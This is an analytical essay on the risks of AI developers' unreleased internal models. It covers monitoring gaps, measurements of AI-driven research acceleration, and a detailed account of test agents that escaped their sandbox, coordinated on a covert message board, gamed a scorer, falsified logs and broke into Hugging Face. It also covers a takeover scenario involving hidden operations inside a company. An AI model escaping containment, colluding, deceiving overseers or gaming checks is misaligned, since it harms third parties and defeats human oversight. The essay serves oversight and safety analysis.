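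Monitoring can help against both misuse and misaligned agents, but people see very little of what agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review at most about one in a million. That need not be alarming, since most transcripts are presumably harmless and the automated monitors cover far more than people do. But Anthropic therefore relies heavily on AI monitors, which may have the same blind spots as the agents they check.

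Human approval can be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was covertly promoting. This matters most in the development of successor models, because a person may have to approve a training run or a safety assessment on an agent's advice.

Shutting a model down works against misuse, and against agents still on the company's own computers, if someone acts quickly. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Shutdown cannot recover stolen weights or remove a fault that a successor has already learned. The company would have to find the fault and retrain the successor.

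Privileged access makes internal agents more dangerous than customers' agents, especially if they can start training runs or direct other agents. The company could remove these permissions, but they are much of what makes the agents useful for research. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems also change constantly, because no customers need a stable version. The results of a safety test may therefore describe a version that the company has already changed.

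Outside scrutiny would help with all of these dangers, since outsiders can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not report. Users, researchers and journalists examine a released model. Kwon and Casper contrast the secrecy around internal models with the rules for nuclear plants and new drugs. US government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, and drug makers must send regulators their trial plans and results before and during testing.

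Internal models now get some outside scrutiny. For its 2026 assessment, METR had access to the four participating companies' most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But the companies took part voluntarily, could withdraw without anyone knowing and could redact information about themselves. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. This scrutiny is much better than nothing, but a company with something serious to hide could have declined to take part.

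The table shows whether withholding a model is enough to block each danger. "No" means that the company needs some other protection. It does not indicate how likely the danger is.

| Danger | Blocked by withholding? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outside customers | Yes | They have no access, unless the company makes exceptions for partners |
| Mass adoption of a flawed model | Yes | Only the developer relies on the model |
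| Irreversible spread of published weights | Yes | There are no public copies to download |
| Theft of the weights | No | Someone could steal the weights even if nobody uses the model |
| Misuse by an employee | No | Staff may have access to versions with fewer safeguards |
| Secret concentration of power | Partly | The model stays out of most institutions, but leaders have it to themselves |
| Misaligned agents in company operations | No | The agents still have access to the company's systems and perhaps the internet |
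| Faults passed on to successors | No | The model can help to build another model that the company releases |

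## How much do developers rely on unreleased models?

Several of the dangers that remain when a company withholds a model increase as the company gives the model more work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed measurements of their own use of AI in research, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to work out how much faster the company's models were improving. Researchers at both companies clearly rely on AI for a large part of their work. Their reliance on unreleased models is harder to determine, because most of the published figures combine released and unreleased models.

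### Agents in OpenAI's research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, gives the fullest account of agent use. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or 24.8 hours, for every workday of human labour. Researchers reach such a total by running several agents at once, and those agents can start others.

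Running time measures how long agents work, whether or not they succeed. An agent that spends five hours failing to fix a bug adds more to the count than one that fixes it in ten minutes. The ratio shows that agents have become a routine part of research at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that research there is three or four times as fast.

Spending rose just as steeply. At the start of the year the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were using as much as $23,000 a day. These are list prices, and OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models.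 The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI also tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose as use of Codex spread, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a great deal over the same period. Researchers with more computing power would run more experiments even if their tools had stayed the same.

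OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August the agents were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small part of their output.

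OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", which estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

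In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The success rates also depend on which jobs researchers choose to hand over to agents. If researchers hand over harder jobs as their trust grows, the rates will understate how much the agents have improved. If they don't hand over jobs that agents would fail, the rates will overstate how much of the work agents could do.

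OpenAI has mixed reasons for publishing all this. It had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it used the first report to announce that it had succeeded. But at the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that warned of the dangers of this acceleration and called for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

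### Code and staff surveys

*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad their code. Its staff were divided on quality, but many thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about as good by the time of the essay.

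In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams about how much AI helps them. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kind of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint. It asks Anthropic to publish the question and how long people took to answer it, and to state its leaders' considered view precisely.

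METR (2026) ran a more careful survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It separated gains in speed from gains in value. If a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the gain in speed is large and the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. On one version of the question, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

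Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts could be heavily overrepresented. It looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about METR's early 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

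The survey asked about AI tools in general, so it helps gauge what AI did for technical workers in early 2026 but isn't evidence about unreleased models.

In May 2026 METR criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because too few people had answered it, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing made calibrated answers unlikely. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR nonetheless agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key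 field.

Anthropic's March poll had many more respondents than its earlier surveys, some of which had fewer than 20. But respondents still had to imagine a month of work without AI, which is difficult for anyone who no longer works without it.

### What an unreleased model adds

The March poll, taken in the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, is the most direct published measurement of an unreleased model in internal use. But it compared working with the model to working without AI. Much, and possibly most, of the fourfold gain would have been available from Opus 4.6, which customers could already use.

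To measure what a company gains from an unreleased model, researchers need to compare it with the best public one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that made roughly this comparison, though both models were public by then. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic introduced the two models only months apart, so a lead of a few months may give a company a substantial advantage.

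This result avoids the weaknesses of self-reports, because METR measured performance instead of asking about it. However, it comes from a single task with a clear score, the kind that AI does best. Anthropic gives each new model a similar optimisation task without human help. Claude Opus 4 made the starting code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as a real speed-up in training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. More broadly, METR (2026) wrote in July that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that a leading company already uses.

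OpenAI's September report offers an indirect clue about another model, Astra, which was still unreleased when the company restricted it to more secure research environments on 7 August. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use of other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed. That share measures research on an unreleased model, not research that the model carried out, but it shows how much of a company's effort can go into a system the public has not seen. Anthropic's remark that staff used its unreleased "Model 2" heavily also suggests substantial reliance, though "heavily" is hard to compare with anything.

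Better data exists but is not public. METR saw nonpublic information on internal use at all four companies it studied for its early-2026 assessment, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

### Use outside research

Companies also use AI to keep their products and systems running. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

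Anthropic also uses Claude to check every proposed change to its codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can go in. When Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. The check is valuable, but a fault in the reviewer could let a flaw reach customers who never use the model behind it.

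At OpenAI, coding agents now provide much of the technical support that researchers used to get from each other. Posts in one of the main support channels fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. OpenAI's study of how agents are transforming work found that the heaviest Codex users on its staff ran many hours of agent work in a single day.

Most of these accounts are about software, and many don't name the model. For example, the 800 fixes might have come from Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 or both. The accounts do show that internal models can have access to live systems, which creates a risk that agents will misuse their permissions even if the models don't speed up research.

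### How faster work becomes faster progress

A tool that makes one part of research five times faster speeds up research as a whole by less than that. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 60 of those hours of work at five times the speed. Those 60 hours shrink to 12 and the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 52 hours, an overall speed-up of about 1.9 times.

In general, if a share *f* of the work goes *s* times faster, then:

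overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the example, *f* is 0.6 and *s* is 5. With that speed-up, a company that used a model privately for six months would do work that would otherwise have taken about 11.5 months. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the other 40 hours of work would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5.

The table gives the overall speed-up for other values.

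| Share of work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |

Once AI does its share of the work quickly, further speedups have to come mostly from giving it a larger share. A company can work nearly twice as fast while people still do 40% of the original work. Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of such a large acceleration before AI could do the whole job, and METR objected to this.

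Amdahl's law assumes that researchers need the same mix of work as before, but they can shift towards work that has become faster. If code takes almost no time to write, a researcher may test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. In a July note on Anthropic's eightfold code figure, METR (2026) allowed for this with a standard economic model called Cobb–Douglas. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their productivity in this model rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. Amdahl's law gives about 1.8 for an eightfold speed-up of half the work. METR also tried versions in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got 2.33 to 2.66. All of these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which Anthropic doubts.

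Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes the work of both people and AI, and compute is the computing power available for research. If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46%, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46.

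The same formula provides a check on Anthropic's poll. If AI had multiplied all research labour by four, progress would have been about 2.1 times as fast even with no extra computing power. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview put the speed-up in its research and development at well below two times. The gap could exist because the poll overstated the gains, as Anthropic suspected, or because the gains on people's main projects did not extend to the rest of the company's work.

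Amdahl's law also describes a single moment, whereas a company can use each model to build a better one. Suppose that after six months the company has a new model that speeds up 80% of the work by a factor of ten. The overall speed-up rises from 1.9 to about 3.6, so the next six months yield about 21 months of work at the old pace. The full year yields 33 months of work, compared with 23 if the company had kept the first model. These numbers are invented, and the growth could easily be slower. Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people may need more time to check the work of more capable agents.

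If staff used a private model for two months, the average lead METR estimated in early 2026, and worked at 1.9 times their old pace, they would do about 3.8 months of work. Secrecy wouldn't account for all of the roughly 1.8 extra months, since staff could have gained some of that with good public models.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

METR tried to measure the progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method and results in detail.

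The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, but called this highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

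*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is roughly right, but METR compared the recent pace with the average over 19 months, and only on well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

Press reports also credited AI with most of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, not 80% of the progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, which is a little under 40% of current progress. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of 1.9 times.

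METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's models also now get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

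Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks that with these models included, progress can no longer be explained as a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that explanation, so outsiders may notice an acceleration late.

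The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

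In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2", and the private evidence doesn't seem to have favoured a lower number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, though Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

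### Do bottlenecks cancel the gains?

Even if AI writes most of the code, it may not speed up research much. People have overestimated its benefits before, and the measures that have risen fastest (lines of code, agent hours and spending) track activity rather than research progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. As AI takes over the easy tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of people's time and limit the speed of the whole project.

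Some of these bottlenecks have already appeared. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. In OpenAI's data for the six months to July 2026, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described signs that this might change soon.

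Anthropic replies that research depends less on flashes of insight than people think. It says that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at this. The company also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It then asked several models what to do next, without showing them what followed. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model of five months earlier.

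That test makes the models look better than they are, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had done badly. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company that took all of Claude's advice would avoid some mistakes but make new ones. The result is consistent with Claude being able to help good researchers but not yet replace their judgement.

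In one experiment, Anthropic had a group of AI agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, after 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

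METR's estimate addresses the worry about self-reports better, because it measures what the models can do instead of how productive people feel. But it is weaker evidence of what caused the acceleration that began in late 2025, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

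Computing power is the most serious alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Suppose AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match. Under the earlier formula, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have increased it by only 46%.

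If the company bought the extra computers because AI had made them more useful, AI was also indirectly responsible for the part of the gain that came from those computers. But a company that cannot get more computers will gain much less from a better model, however heavily its staff use it.

METR and the sceptics disagree more about the near future than about the present. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The finding is important if it holds, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind it, so sceptics have little to examine. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a company can work around some limits, since its researchers quickly redirected most of the computing power they could no longer use for that model. Developers would make similar substitutions under any rule that delayed using a new model to build the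 next one.

The need for revenue may also limit private use. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power. The leading companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. A company that kept its best models entirely to itself would give up some of that revenue.

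## Have unreleased models caused harm?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack when they escaped the isolated test environment. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

That summer, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, as *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported. One of the most serious cases happened while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos, according to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in is much better documented. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party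 impact from misaligned models* still described it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found.

This incident is also an unusually direct test of the argument that a dangerous model would not be released. The prototype harmed another company even though OpenAI had no plan to release it.

### From training to disclosure

The trouble began in training. For many tasks, OpenAI had not given its agents internet access or any way to contact each other. On 12 May, an agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents to upload a file it needed but could not reach. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the service became a message board. Two weeks later, agents were also reaching the internet without permission.

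Training may have encouraged this, because OpenAI found that cheating had sometimes earned a reward. For example, one agent that was asked to recreate a piece of software exploited a flaw in the test to copy the original, and got a high reward. Complex cheating like this and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype.

The July test was ExploitGym, in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, which gave a persistent model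 a long time to spend on tasks it could not solve honestly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test, and they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff take the misused service offline and begin repairs |
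| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

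Hugging Face found the intruders before OpenAI knew about the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the agents' activity as early as May, and the company accepts that some of those early signs could have led it to act sooner.

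### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys for several of the company's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and put part of it in public datasets. OpenAI's technical report also describes an agent that altered a private repository and proposed a code change, which never reached the live product.

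The consequences could have been much worse if the agents had tampered with the models that developers download from the site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

The agents also used four accounts on other online services and took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. They broke into OpenAI too. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of its research infrastructure and, according to Sabin, could read 956 stored secrets. That day, a second internal-only model, from the same family as Astra, regained administrator access to an internal service using material the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

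The known harm was therefore to data, security and a lot of people's time, which is far from a catastrophe. But the number of agents and the damage they did depended partly on luck. Hugging Face's staff contained the intrusion, but many of the agents also stopped running for reasons that outside investigators could not establish. Kahn reports that the investigators thought OpenAI had probably ended those agents' tests without realising what the agents were doing.

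### What OpenAI did with the model

OpenAI stopped the hacking test and, by 23 July, had shut down the prototype's whole family of models and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. Any of the derived models could have inherited the prototype's faults. On 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more snapshot.

OpenAI also changed how it trains and tests models. It began building more isolated sandboxes and restricted their internet access. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing, an automated system must now monitor its written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they should pause the work. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run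 was still on hold in late August.

These expensive steps suggest that OpenAI took the incident seriously. They also show that a developer can do a lot to make an unreleased model safer without deciding whether to release it.

### Was GPT-5.6 Sol already public?

Some of the agents ran on the prototype and others on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about to become OpenAI's flagship product. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave 9 July as the date for public access, and Tarre's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (2026) confirmed the launch the next day. Sol was therefore not yet public when the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, but it had been public for two days when the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

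Unlike the version of Sol that customers had, the copies in the test ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. They played a much smaller part in the incident than the prototype did. About 95% of the agents ran on the prototype, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Sol agents posted on the message board, broke into one Hugging Face server using a method another agent had already found, and copied a small amount of private data.

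So unreleased models were not entirely to blame for the incident. Sol was also involved, and OpenAI was testing it with few of its safeguards in the same week that customers were using it with all of them.

### How the case bears on the argument

LeCun's argument assumes that a developer will discover a danger in time, that it will then withhold the model, and that withholding the model will be enough to prevent harm. The second assumption made no difference here because OpenAI was keeping the prototype to itself from the start. Even the most cautious release policy would not have prevented the model from breaking into Hugging Face.

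The incident also complicates the first assumption. Developers use tests like ExploitGym to find out whether a model is dangerous, and in this case the test itself gave the model the opportunity to do harm. A careful company that intended to release a model would run the same kind of test.

Keeping the model private did help afterwards. The weights were on OpenAI's own computers and no customers depended on the prototype, so the company could shut it down within days of discovering the problem.

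The case is weaker evidence about how unreleased models behave under normal safeguards, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have caught the agents. In tests after the incident, a model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

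This is plausible, but OpenAI ran these tests itself and had already used its knowledge of what happened to make its monitor better at recognising the behaviour. A monitor will naturally do well on an incident its designers have studied, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

A hacking test also differs from ordinary internal use. A small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype for research, but the break-in did not come from that work. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents before July. But a coding agent may have legitimate access to important systems that the agents in the test had to break into.

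### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate its models' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says the investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, sending about 70,000 messages in total. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

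The investigators also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected the usual explanation, which OpenAI gave at first, that the models broke in to steal the answers. Within hours of finding each other on the message board, the agents had already verified a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it as intended, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it.

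The agents gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check. They had read about the test online and misunderstood how OpenAI ran it. The incident therefore looks more like extremely ambitious cheating that got out of hand than a plan to escape human control.

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that agents repeatedly tried to replace the records of their actions with false ones, but mostly failed. Some volunteered to end their own runs early if that would help the group. The investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating and found between three and six, none of which did so.

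However, OpenAI's account quotes some agents that read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. It also describes agents that dropped their own tasks to collect passwords and access for the group. One agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real system and stopped, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A model that usually recognises a limit may still cross it if other agents urge it to.

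Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay. Platformer quotes her as writing that it seemed "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worried that agents that cooperated and deceived on a still larger scale might try to keep a hidden operation running inside the company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security. She expected that within about six months, frontier agents would be capable of setting up such an operation.

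Cotra had studied the transcripts closely, so her opinion deserves weight. But "50% of the way" is hard to interpret, and the investigators did not present the figure as a joint finding. The steps she describes would also require agents to pursue a shared goal long after the test was over, whereas in July most of them were still trying to get a better score.

OpenAI limited the investigators to a set period, which Forlini gives as 7 to 13 July and Jackson and Ford give as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the training in May and the agents' activity in OpenAI's own network after 13 July. Platformer cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pointed out that public evidence does not rule out that agents set up a lasting presence inside OpenAI in that later period, or copied out their own weights, though he doubted that they had.

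The investigators did not have access to the prototype, so they could not run their own experiments to find out why it behaved as it did. OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs, and it provided much more complete data only towards the end of the investigation. Jackson and Ford quote Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the new data greatly changed the team's understanding of what the agents had been trying to do.

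The team of three also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt found the AI's analysis often wrong or overconfident. The team noticed no case of Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

Within these limits, the main findings seem fairly reliable. METR says OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. These are good evidence of what the agents did and why during the week of the attack. For earlier and later events, the public has to rely much more on OpenAI's account. METR called OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents." Jackson and Ford were more critical, because the company under investigation had chosen both the investigators and what they saw.

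Some public authorities have since begun their own inquiries. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

### METR's assessment of internal agents

Months before the break-in, METR had examined the agents that companies use for everyday work. Its *Frontier Risk Report* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR assessed each company's use of AI as a whole instead of examining one model before its launch, and it designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals. This approach suits internal-only models, which are never launched.

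Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored them. METR also ran its own tests and drew on an exercise at Anthropic in which testers acted as attackers. It then asked whether agents could take harmful actions (means), whether they might try to (motive) and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards (opportunity).

METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. A company with strong security measures should therefore have been able to stop it. METR was judging what the agents could have done, and its conclusion does not show that any of them did it.

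The Hugging Face incident came about four months later and partly fits the definition of a rogue deployment. The agents acted without authorisation for more than a week before OpenAI understood what they were doing. But they were not running entirely in secret, because OpenAI's staff had started the test. There were many agents, and they lost their access once people at both companies responded. METR had expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after its assessment. The July incident is consistent with that forecast but supports it only weakly, because the safeguards were deliberately low.

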